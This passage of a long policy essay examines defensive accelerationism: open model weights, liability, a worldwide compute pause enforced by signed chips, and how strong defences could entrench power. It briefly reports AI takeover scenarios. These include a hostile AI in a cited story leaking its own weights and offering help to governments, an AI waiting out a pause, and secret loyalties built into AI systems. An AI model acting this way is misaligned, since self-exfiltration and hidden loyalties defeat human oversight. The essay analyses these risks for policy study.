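Falling costs help attackers too. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, Bernardi and colleagues report, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If the AI work behind an attack became cheaper at that rate, a $1 million job would cost about $260,000 after 14 months. Defenders' AI would get cheaper as well, but that would do little to speed up physical work such as fitting lamps in schools.

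Toner acknowledges limits to her idea. She is pessimistic about our chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years. Someone might also find a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and then there would be no buffer. She says her argument doesn't cover an AI takeover, because people have long experience of criminals getting new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

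### Open model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and change how it behaves. For a small state, having the weights is the closest thing to owning an AI defence outright. A foreign government can't cut off its access in the way the US government did in 2026, when it ordered access to two of Anthropic's models suspended. Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers examine a model and makes it harder for a few companies to dominate the market.

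Developers can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and that some developers release models without any. Restricting access to the weights doesn't always work. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before they release it. Bernardi and colleagues consider this harder to undo than some other safeguards, but a model that knows less virology might be less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease, as well as to bioterrorists. Hacking skill may be even harder to remove selectively, because much of it probably comes from general programming ability.

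Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can still try to train the missing knowledge back in. Researchers would like to make models that resist this retraining. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, includes such resistance in his newsletter's summary of technical capabilities that would help governments control AI, because companies could then distribute the models more widely.

Buterin thinks hostility to open models is becoming riskier. In his view, defence is hopeless mainly when one actor gets too far ahead for anyone else to keep up, so spreading AI helps maintain a balance. He doesn't conclude that openness makes it good to push the frontier forward. Kokotajlo agreed about the hostility, which is surprising from someone so worried about takeover. One reader objected that people already strip the safeguards from many open models, so it isn't obvious that these models favour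 defence.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that as open models spread, hardening the systems people use will matter more than keeping chips away from adversaries. That fits the adaptation buffer well. A company could delay releasing the weights of a model with a dangerous new skill until the people most at risk had prepared. A year-old model can still check a small country's tax software for flaws, though it may miss those that the newest models can find.

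In the story by the AI Futures Project, the hostile AI leaks its own weights and offers to help dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries start using it, partly because the American alternative would leave them dependent on the United States. They can keep their copies for as long as they like, but have no reliable way to tell whose side the AI is on.

### Liability first

Buterin's 2025 follow-up describes what he would support if superintelligence might be only five years away and the defences weren't ready. He starts with liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. He likes it because it doesn't depend on guessing what AI will look like. A California bill, SB 1047, did depend on such a guess. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon trained a very capable one for about $6 million.

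Buterin would make users liable first, since they decide what to do with an AI. That should encourage them to choose tools that respond to a person's instructions over systems that run by themselves. But some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for the damage, so he would consider extending liability to the companies that offer AI as a service and the developers who build it. He also suggests making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give data centres and laboratories a reason to improve their security.

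Liability could do a lot to reduce ordinary harms, but it is much weaker against the worst ones. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and he accepts that lawsuits won't stop them. Liability for hacked equipment could also be hard on small organisations, such as a village clinic that can afford neither good security nor a lawsuit, unless they can buy insurance.

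### A worldwide pause

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He suggests enforcing this through the hardware:

1. Manufacturers add a secure chip to new industrial AI equipment, but not to laptops or phones.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature. At least one of them has no military ties.
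3. The equipment checks for all three signatures and stops working if any is missing.

The same signatures work for every machine, so the three bodies couldn't stop one country's data centres while letting another's run. Exempting an army would also be technically hard. Buterin contrasts this scheme with American export controls on chips, which are based on the idea that only one side can be trusted.

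He doesn't name the three bodies, but the choice would matter a lot because any one of them could stop the world's AI by withholding its signature. It might do so because it had seen a real danger or because a government had threatened its staff. A body could also miss a signature by accident. If each had a 1% chance of doing so in any week, there would be about a 79% chance of at least one accidental shutdown a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would lower that to about 1.5%, but two bodies could then overrule a third that had good reason to stop.

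The scheme would also need years of preparation, because existing equipment doesn't have the chip. If the world's stock of AI hardware doubled every year and nobody retired the old machines, it would take a little over three years before 90% of the stock could be stopped. In the AI Futures Project's story, governments have to shut down about 90% of AI computing by hand while factories spend nearly a year making new chips, and this works only because people had already invested in the necessary technology.

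The more governments cut legal computing power, the bigger a problem hidden machines become. Governments in the story hope to keep undeclared computing below 5% of the world's total. If legal machines were cut to 10% of the original total, hidden machines with 5% would have half as much power as the legal ones. After a 99% cut, they would have five times as much. Defenders would also have less AI for designing vaccines and checking code, though anyone who had downloaded a small open model could still run it on a laptop.

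A pause would gradually lose its effect as AI became more efficient. If AI became ten times more efficient every year, for example, the improvements would cancel out a tenfold cut in computing power in one year and a hundredfold cut in two. Progress would probably be slower with so little computing power for research, so the effect might last longer. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do now. They are meant to give people time to install filters, fix software and prepare the public for deception.

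A switch that three offices control is hard to call decentralised, but its power is at least narrow. The three bodies couldn't read anyone's messages, choose who may use AI, or control personal computers. Other plans go much further. Clark's summary includes tracking important AI researchers and monitoring their computers. Buterin's version is probably about as limited as a worldwide pause could be, but it still needs inspectors who can enter any large data centre, including military ones.

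The power to restart the machines would be harder to divide fairly than the power to stop them. Because the machines need all three signatures to run, any one of the bodies could prolong a two-year pause by refusing to sign, for as long as the chips remained in use. Manufacturers could set the chips to restart automatically after two years, but a hostile AI could then wait out the pause.

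## How successful defence could fix a distribution of power in place

If the defences arrived in time and worked as well as their supporters hope, cities would stay open during outbreaks, most hackers would fail, and invading armies would lose more than they could gain. Nearly everyone would be safer. But people have often used force to change who holds power, for better and for worse, and such attempts would rarely succeed.

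Successful defence could entrench power in at least four ways. Whatever each state holds when the defences are built becomes hard to take from it. Protection may go mainly to states and companies instead of the people who live under them. Suppliers of chips, AI models, software updates and approvals may gain lasting leverage over everyone who needs them. Bad rulers have less reason to fear invasion.

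### Four powers and a threshold

Suppose four powers hold 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the world's resources. Under the contest model's threshold rule, an attacker wins if it has more than k times the defender's resources.

A small defensive advantage can still end with one ruler. At k = 2, the largest power can take either of the two smallest, because its 50 is more than twice what either has. It can't take the power with 30, which would require more than 60. But if it conquers the power with 15 and keeps all of its resources, it will have 65, which is enough. The two remaining powers could then survive only by defending each other, since together they have 35 and an attacker would need more than 70.

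At k = 12, no single power can take another. Even the largest would need more than 60 to take the smallest. It could reach that with one ally, since it would have 80 with the second-largest power or 65 with the third. The smallest power would be safe from the other three combined only if k were at least 19.

Successful defence protects a power's share regardless of how the power acquired it. If the largest power conquered half its territory last year, raising k from 2 to 12 protects those conquests as well as it protects the smallest power's independence.

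Growth can still upset this balance. The largest power starts with ten times the resources of the smallest. If it grows 3 percentage points a year faster, the ratio passes 12 after about six years, and the largest can then take the smallest without help. The table shows how long the smallest would be safe from the largest at other values. For simplicity, the table assumes that the smallest power doesn't grow.

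| Defensive advantage (k) | Largest grows 1% a year | Largest grows 3% a year | Largest grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 years | 6 years | Under 1 year |
| 20 | 70 years | 23 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 231 years | 78 years | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 463 years | 156 years | 18 years |

So a high k slows change, but it makes the shares permanent only if growth gaps close or k keeps rising. In the middle column, k would have to rise by 3% a year indefinitely just to keep the smallest power safe. Even a country that is safe from conquest may have little say over prices, technical standards or treaties once its neighbour is 100 times richer.

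Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers a much faster change in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A lead widens when growth speeds up, as Buterin argued about rival AIs. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output. Growth then speeds up sooner in larger economies. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

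Suppose we apply his growth formula to the largest and smallest powers, and the largest power's output would become infinite after 20 years. In practice, something would slow its growth before then. Its output passes 12 times the smallest power's after 3.6 years, 100 times after 18.2 years and 1,000 times after 19.8 years. Raising k from 100 to 1,000 would give the smallest power another 78 years of safety in the middle column of the table, but less than two years under this formula.

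Trade could prevent this. The largest power has exactly half the world's resources, so if the other three traded freely with one another, they could grow as a single bloc and keep up. Davidson finds copying a stronger objection, since countries that are behind can adopt what others have invented. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. RAND, an American research institute, describes a similar disagreement about whether rivals would erode an early lead by investing and imitating, or the leader could make its lead permanent.

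Copying helps small countries stay independent because it stops the leader from getting further ahead. But if k is high, closing the growth gaps also helps to keep everyone's share at its starting level.

### From entrenchment to lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that some arrangements could last far longer than 78 years with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. They say that lock-in happens when people go from being quite uncertain how something will turn out in the long run to being much less uncertain. This covers more than arrangements that never change. If a war settled which country would dominate the world, for example, that could count as lock-in even if the winner later changed its form of government many times.

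In the past, rulers died, their successors had other ideas, and officials reinterpreted the rules. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), summarises how a dominant power could use AGI to avoid this. The power would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and build police and military robots that obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy every copy. As later versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution.

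Finnveden and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. It would be secure mainly because it had no strong rivals, much like Drexler's leading force, so the argument doesn't require a high k. Besides agreement among those powers, which is a large condition, the argument requires developers to build AGI and reliably give it the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues also address whether this outcome is possible much more than how likely it is.

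MacAskill gives defence a larger role. He argues that a country could use AGI to lock in its institutions without ruling the world, provided it kept a stable share of global power. Two countries could also write a treaty and have AGI enforce it, if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey the treaty. If defence stayed much easier than attack, the world could settle into a permanent balance of power with no dominant country. The starting distribution of resources would then matter enormously. MacAskill doesn't say whether this would be good or bad overall.

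He acknowledges that past periods of strong defence were temporary, because attackers eventually found ways around castles and trenches. For the balance to last, defence would have to keep its advantage until technological maturity, the point when people have discovered essentially everything there is to discover. Nobody could then invent a weapon that lowered k. Differences in growth between countries would probably shrink too, since there would be no new technologies and countries could grow only by using more resources.

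MacAskill's main example is space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the result would still depend heavily on the first allocation. He argues that settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technology, because small spacecraft would need very little energy compared with what the sun produces.

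This argument depends on a long chain of assumptions. MacAskill thinks it likely that AGI will arrive this century and bring explosive technological progress, and he expects some people to try to keep whatever power they gain. People have often done so in the past, but there is much less historical support for assuming that defence will keep its advantage through every future invention, so a permanent balance of power seems to me the weakest of the routes he describes. Still, entrenchment can do lasting damage even if it isn't permanent at first.

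MacAskill explains this with his idea of "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government can probably stay in power for ten years. It uses that time to secure another 20 years, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it will almost certainly lose it eventually. But if it halves that chance each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. The 23 years of safety in the table could give a ruler enough time to find a way to stay longer.

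### Who gets the protection

The four-power example treats each power as a single actor, but a country contains a government and a population, which may want different things. Suppose that in the smallest power, the government controls 2 of the 5 units of resources and the population controls 3. If neither had a defensive advantage, a united population could overthrow the government. If only the government had defences with a k of 12, the population would need more than 24 units to overthrow it. If only the population had them, the government would need more than 36 units to force it to obey. From abroad, the country might look equally well defended in both cases.

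A respirator protects whoever wears it, while a missile shield mostly helps whoever is in charge. Other defences could do either, depending on who runs them. For example, the operator of a sensor that detects a virus in a block of flats can use it to warn the residents or to help the police decide which doors to lock.

Companies can use defences in the same way. A firm might secure its data centre so well that no saboteur could get in, and then refuse to let inspectors in either. A government could usually still fine the firm or cut off its electricity. That would be harder if the firm generated its own power and could move its work to another country.

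Protection is also likely to go to those who already have money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old computer systems and few resources. AI helps their attackers, but these organisations can't make good use of it for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries without access to the best models are in much the same position.

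Unequal protection could be worse for weak powers than no progress. Suppose the power with 50% reaches a k of 12, while the others stay at 2. The other three together have only 50 units and would need more than 600 to defeat it. It can still take either of the two smallest. Before its defences improved, the largest power had to worry that the others might attack while its army was away.

### Suppliers who can withdraw it

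A country's safety can also depend on somebody else's product. Suppose the smallest power has a k of 12 with a supplier's regular software updates and a k of 8 without them. The largest power has ten times its resources, so it could conquer the country only if the updates stopped. This gives the supplier power over the country without attacking anyone, and perhaps without even making a threat, because the country can do the same calculation.

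Starlink showed how this works with satellites, as did the American order that led Anthropic to suspend two of its AI models in 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans. Businesses in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

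The government ended the order on 30 June, after eighteen days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Such a brief order hardly entrenches power, but the legal power behind it remains. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. A June executive order also created a standing process for the government to review such models before release.

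Few countries could become suppliers themselves. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced AI, and the cost of developing the best models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued for five years, the cost would be 32 to 525 times as high.

Switching models may not help much either, since both may run on the same company's chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, found that control becomes more concentrated further up the chain, towards the basic inputs. It also cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that companies with market power have the means and the motive to gain political power, which they can use to protect their market position. Such leverage can last longer than the product that created it.

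However, suppliers who use their leverage give customers a reason to leave. The United States used to make its satellite navigation signal, GPS, less accurate for civilians. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Even close allies didn't want to rely on an American promise. But these systems took many years to build, and only large powers managed it. Most countries gained a choice of suppliers but still depend on having one.

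Open models, which no supplier can take back, give small countries a similar choice. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested AI models on a simulated attack against a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. But China could stop its companies from releasing future models, and a country that kept using an old one would slowly fall behind.

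Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers where they can, and pool resources with their neighbours. These measures could let them manage without a supplier for a year or two, but wouldn't make them independent.

### Rulers with nothing to fear from abroad

In 1979, a Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, where they had killed well over a million people. The same year, Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin, the brutal ruler of Uganda. If either regime could have held off an army ten times its strength, it might have lasted many more years.

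Foreign armies have also overthrown elected governments and kept dictators in power, so it is hard to say whether a world without invasions would have better rulers on average. Security can make governments more relaxed, as it did in nineteenth-century Britain. But fear of invasion has sometimes given ordinary people bargaining power. Governments needed millions of soldiers and factory workers to fight the two world wars, which helped people win concessions. In 1918, Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote, partly because it was hard to refuse those who had fought. A ruler whose automated defences can hold the border needs less help from the public.

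What matters most is therefore whether people can resist their own government, and most defences against outsiders do nothing for that. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power from inside a country. Like Buterin, they worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

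- A head of government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that appear to serve everyone, including military ones.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is especially good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

These coups would happen behind the country's defences, and the plotters might take control of those defences too. The k of 12 that had kept the country safe would also make the coup much harder to reverse.

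Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and check them for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. If one supplier makes all of an army's robots, a single hidden instruction could give plotters control of all of them. If three independent suppliers each make a third, plotters who control one supplier have a third of the robots and face the other two-thirds. This is a kind of decentralisation that d/acc's supporters should like, but it happens inside a government, where most of the protective tools in earlier sections have no effect.

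Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill's follow-up to his essay on lock-in, also lists preventing democracies from becoming autocratic as one of the main ways to avoid autocracy after AGI. Good defences against other countries make this more urgent, because those countries would be less able to reverse a turn to autocracy.

MacAskill gives an extreme example of what such a failure could lead to. If Stalin had been able to train an AGI that closely imitated his personality, he could have filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. The copies would not have aged, and there would have been no succession struggle when he died. MacAskill adds that a later dictator might not need to watch the population if most of it consisted of digital beings he had designed to support him.

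### Losing power without an attack

People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans have kept some influence over economies, cultures and states partly because these systems can't work without people. People influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by doing work that they can refuse to do. Both kinds of influence could weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking.

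States would need less from their citizens. Governments now rely on the public for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for enough consent to govern. If 80% of a government's revenue depends on people's work, a general strike would soon cost it most of its income. If AI did nearly all the work and taxes on AI companies supplied 95% of revenue, the same strike would cost the government at most 5%. People might still have the vote, but politicians would have less reason to fear ignoring it.

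No filter, patch or interceptor protects people against this, because nobody is attacking them. A high k might help indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues give competition between states as one reason governments would hand more and more work to AI, since those that held back could fall behind. If no state could conquer another, a government could safely keep people in important jobs even when machines were more efficient. It would still face economic competition, though, and so would companies, whether or not their country was safe from attack.

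The change could begin well before AI works entirely by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will probably first compete against teams of humans and AI. If the people in these teams let AI shape their judgements too much, their work could reflect values they wouldn't have chosen without it. Customers might still prefer that work because it was faster or better. A newspaper could lose readers to such a rival without any censorship.

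*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People might instead notice and object while governments still needed their taxes. Voters could, for instance, demand a stake in AI companies or laws that kept certain decisions in human hands. I think this is the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but it works only if people act early, because a government that had excellent defences and no longer needed its citizens would be very difficult to persuade.

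### What could still move power

The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and no realistic fear of invasion, yet it collapsed in 1991. Its economy was failing, many of its people had stopped believing in the system, and its republics wanted to leave. When hardliners tried to stop the collapse with a coup that August, some of the troops they relied on refused to storm the Russian parliament. Persuasion can therefore bring down a state that no foreign army could defeat, but it works much less well if the soldiers are machines that obey only their commander.

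Migration can also shift power, since a ruler whose workers leave has less to tax. Around three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. As the wall showed, a government can use a fortified border against its own people, and cheap sensors and drones would make a closed border much easier to guard. Trade is harder for a ruler to stop without being hurt too. A small country that makes something everyone wants can gain influence without fighting, though by Zingales's argument the richest traders may use their gains to keep newcomers out.

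New inventions are probably the strongest reason to doubt that any balance of power would last. Cannon ended the security of medieval castles, and somebody might find a cheap way around the defences that d/acc's supporters want to build. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to develop superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed, unless others quickly stopped it. If so, even a k of 1,000 against today's weapons would not guarantee that the four powers kept their shares, and the project that overturned the balance could be better placed than any of them to lock in its own share.

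## Whether proponents see lasting power balances as a feature or a risk

Supporters of d/acc agree that nobody should be able to conquer everyone else. They have written much less about who should hold what power once conquest becomes impossible. Some consider a permanently fixed balance of power one of the worst possible outcomes, some look forward to a stalemate, and others don't mention the subject.

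### Buterin's limit on dominance

When Buterin restated d/acc in 2025, he objected to technology that lets a "singular elite" decide what is true or good for everyone. His 2023 essay had already mentioned people who expect the rich to use technology to "entrench their power over the poor", and libertarians who fear that some technologies will centralise power.

In *Balance of power*, published in December 2025, Buterin argues that people have good reasons to fear governments, companies and mobs, but also want the progress that powerful groups can bring. He wants these groups to compete with and restrain one another.

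A balance of power is hard to maintain when size brings an advantage. If a company with twice its rival's resources can make more than twice the progress, its lead will keep growing. In the past, such leads were limited because large organisations were hard to run and knowledge spread as workers changed jobs and rivals copied products. Automation makes large organisations easier to run, and a company can now let millions of people use its software without letting any of them inspect or change it. Buterin therefore wants governments and programmers to help technology spread. He also proposes a moral rule that people should try to have a large effect on the world and make others more capable, but should not seek to dominate.

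Buterin's rule allows each power's share to change. The four powers in the earlier example held 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the world's resources. If they held 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% a century later, their order would have reversed, but no power would be closer to ruling the rest. Someone who wanted a fixed distribution would have to prevent that change. Spreading technology could even contribute to it. If the smallest power grew 4% a year by copying others and the largest grew 1%, the ratio of the largest power's resources to the smallest's would halve in about 24 years without any fighting.

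Buterin probably wants a world that nobody can dominate, whether or not today's distribution of power changes. This is an inference, because he doesn't work through what happens when good defences protect a distribution that is already unfair. He comes closest when he rejects a world of lords and castles. *Balance of power* presents d/acc as a way to make spreading technology safer, since spreading it gives more people dangerous tools. But the same defences would protect a company or government that had grown too large before the technology spread.

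Tyrannies that no foreign army can remove are a harder problem for Buterin. He could reply that encrypted messages and electricity generated at home help people hold out against their own government. He could also argue that a power strong enough to remove every tyrant could install one wherever it liked. That is a good argument against letting one power police the world, but it does little to help people whose ruler has robot soldiers and controls the border.

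### Voluntary cooperation and unequal starts

The Foresight Institute's plan for a divided shield comes from *Gaming the Future* (2022), a book by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. In the updated edition, Duettmann (2024) links the book's themes to the d/acc community.

The book's main principle is voluntary cooperation. Because people want different things, the book favors changes that everyone involved has agreed to. Foresight Institute's *Overview*, an early chapter, calls a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

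This principle disadvantages anyone who starts with little. Moving 5 units from the largest power to the smallest would double the smallest power's share, but it wouldn't be Pareto-preferred, because the largest would have less. Even if the largest had stolen those units a year earlier, it could refuse to return them under this principle.

Miller and colleagues give a partial reply in an updated version of the last chapter, *Iterate the Game*. They treat people's rights over their own bodies as non-negotiable and every other right as a convention, so people could negotiate new property rights, for example over resources in space. But they also value simple conventions for their stability. Eighteen is an arbitrary age for adulthood, and people keep it partly because any more accurate rule would be more complicated. An arbitrary division of wealth could last for the same reason.

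The original chapter, Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, asks whether a book that opposes locked-in futures is creating one by promoting particular arrangements. It answers that nobody can avoid influencing the future, because doing nothing also leaves later generations with a set of rivals and weapons. It instead proposes testing whether future people should expect to do better by keeping an arrangement than by trying to overthrow it.

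Strong defences make that test easier for a bad arrangement to pass. Suppose a group would hold 40 units after a successful revolt and nothing after a failed one. If a revolt has a 20% chance of success, it is worth 8 units on average, so the arrangement has to offer the group more than 8. If better defences cut the chance to 2%, the revolt is worth 0.8 units, and an offer of 1 is enough. The authors also hope that future people will be "immensely better off" under the arrangement than without it. That is a better standard, because rulers can't meet it just by making revolt hopeless.

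Miller and colleagues at the Foresight Institute are most open about the risk when they discuss the shield they propose. In the chapter on physical threats, they admit to a "great fear" that the shield would be a permanent military takeover. They would still try to build it, because they expect someone else to build a system with even fewer controls.

The precedents the authors choose lasted for centuries but weren't permanent. The Peace of Westphalia, the settlement of 1648 that ended the Thirty Years' War, kept dozens of military powers in balance before it collapsed. The American founders weren't confident that their constitution would prevent a dictatorship. The authors think its division of power works less well than it once did, but they still count the constitution as a success. They want to give their descendants a balance that they can adjust.

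The balance also has to survive the arrival of AI. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* accepts that voluntary cooperation could break down if one entity grew almost as large as the rest of the world combined. It offers the hope that many specialised AIs will keep one another in check. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) calls the book very optimistic about this. The criticism is fair, because AIs built with similar methods could easily share the same faults.

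### Agreement between groups that differ

In *Plurality* (2024), Glen Weyl, who helped design quadratic funding, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, look for a path between techno-libertarianism and centralised control of AI. In the chapter *A Widening Gulf*, they treat the conflict between technology and democracy as more fundamental than the rivalry between great powers. They are more interested in how groups that disagree can work together than in armies or borders, so any view on military entrenchment has to be inferred from their ideas about how groups should share decisions.

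In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin (2024) says he finds the philosophy useful because leaving people alone is not enough to keep them free. Modern information technology helps the people who receive it but can also give its creator continuing power over them, and public goods matter more than they used to. People therefore need ways to make decisions together.

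*Plurality* describes degressive proportionality, where larger groups get more votes in total but fewer per member. In a version that goes back to the British scientist Lionel Penrose, a group's votes rise with the square root of its size. If the four powers' shares represented population, this rule would reduce the largest power's share of the votes from 50% to 38% and raise the smallest's from 5% to 12%.

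These votes would change as populations changed, so the rule doesn't lock in a distribution. Its effect does depend on who speaks for each group. If a tyrant ruled the smallest power, the extra votes would go to the tyrant. The largest power could also pretend to be two groups of 25, which would give it about 41% more votes than one group of 50. Someone would therefore have to decide what counts as a separate group.

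Requiring agreement between groups can also protect the existing order. In Community Notes, a true note stays hidden if one political camp rejects it. If land reform needed the support of both landlords and tenants, the landlords could keep their land by refusing. Weyl and Tang could reply that reforms last longer when the losing side accepts them, and that minorities need protection from majorities. Both points are reasonable, but a society that started with an unjust division would still need a way to change it without the consent of those who benefit from it.

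### When inequality stops changing

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry most about power becoming entrenched. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that once AI can replace most workers, "current power imbalances might be amplified and then turned immutable".

Rich people and companies currently need talented workers, who are hard to find and may prefer to start a rival business. If an AI could do the same work, anyone with enough money could buy thousands of copies, and people without money would lose their main way to move up. The best case Drago and Laine describe is like a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives comfortably but hardly anyone can change their position. They also expect something like a caste system between countries, because governments would probably not extend a basic income to foreigners.

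They support d/acc anyway. In the final part of their series, they argue that a catastrophe would give governments an excuse to centralise power, and that preventing it would remove that excuse. They cite the economist Robert Higgs, who found that governments tend to gain powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards.

But Drago and Laine also rely on Walter Scheidel, who concluded in *The Great Leveler*, his history of inequality, that large falls in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Air filters and vaccines would make pandemics rarer, and a strong defensive advantage would discourage total war. If d/acc worked, it would remove much of what has reduced inequality in the past. Drago and Laine don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the history they accept and the strategy they endorse.

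Drago and Laine would rather reduce inequality deliberately than through a disaster such as a plague, which nobody should want even if it might raise wages. They suggest a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays part of the returns to citizens, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards. But by their reading of history, political choice has almost never levelled incomes on a large scale. They therefore want people to gain skills, data and property while their work is still valuable, so that they don't have to depend on others' generosity later.

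Proponents don't expect defensive accelerationism to work forever. They accept that AI may eventually outdo people at nearly everything, but they think temporary solutions can still be worth trying. They argue that a few more years in which people matter economically would give voters time to act, and that later generations would know more than we do.

### Peace, and national strength

Some supporters sound much happier about a lasting balance. Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* predicts that everyone will end up with similar weapons and little reason to expect to win a fair fight. It recommends accelerating towards this "peaceful equilibrium" and treats the stalemate as a feature because it prevents wars. But people under a cruel government would still need a peaceful way to replace it.

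Others care about the strength of a particular country. Matt Clifford didn't discuss entrenchment when he announced the def/acc start-up programme. In January 2025, however, he wrote an AI plan for the British government, in which he argued that Britain should make advanced AI as well as buy it. This suggests he would welcome a balance in which Britain was harder to pressure, but he didn't present that as the purpose of def/acc.

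A start-up that sells drone defences to a democracy strengthens whoever governs it. Supporters of national defence can reply that voters can replace the government, that allies can buy the same equipment, and that few other customers could pay for it. This is convincing as long as elections are free, but the equipment would also work for a government that voters could no longer replace.

### One ruler, one coalition or many powers

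The case for a lasting balance is strongest when the alternative is a world government. The Foresight Institute authors argue that such a government would be a single point of failure and would attract the people who most wanted to control it. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson's warning that if one government ruled everything, its self-destruction could destroy civilisation. If one of several powers destroyed itself, the others could take over what remained.

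Suppose ten equally populous countries each have an independent 10% chance of falling under a murderous tyrant this century, and a world government would have the same 10% chance. On average, a tenth of humanity ends up under a tyrant either way. But if the world government fell, everyone would be under the tyrant at once. With ten countries, there is about a 65% chance that at least one falls, but only a one in ten billion chance that they all do. The countries that didn't fall could take in refugees and show that people can live differently.

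Several powers can also try different policies and copy what works. Drago and Laine add the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners could never collect all the local knowledge an economy depends on.

The comparison changes if one country can harm the whole world. If any tyrant would release a disease that kills everyone, ten countries have a 65% chance of causing extinction, compared with 10% for the world government. Critics who prefer central control are mostly worried about cases like this. Bostrom thought that strong global governance might be necessary in a vulnerable world. The campaign group PauseAI wants a global body that could decide when developers may train and release AI models, even if individual countries object. Drago and Laine point out that PauseAI concedes that centralising AI "might make takeover risks worse".

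Other critics would rather give a coalition a decisive lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government should lead a project to build superintelligence. In his view, a dictator who built it first could gain complete military power, and a comfortable lead would give democracies time to make the AI safe, which a close race would not.

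Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and limit its rivals' access to chips, then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped opposing it. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. So he too sees a lasting power balance as a feature, provided democracies hold the advantage.

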